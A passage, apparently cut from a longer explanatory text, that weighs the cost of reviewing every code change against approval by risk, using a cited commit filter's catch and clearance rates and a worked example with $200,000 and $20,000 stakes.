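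Rules of this kind also flag many harmless changes. Google's commit filter, for example, caught nearly all the harmful commits but cleared only 30% of the safe ones. If the shop's filter performed equally well and 10 of its 1,000 changes were harmful, people would still have to review about 700. A looser filter would save more time but let more harmful changes through. In the $200,000 example, approval by risk remains cheaper than reviewing everything until the shop wrongly treats about 63 of the 100 sensitive changes as routine. At $20,000, it remains cheaper even if the shop treats all 100 as routine and so relies on the checks alone.
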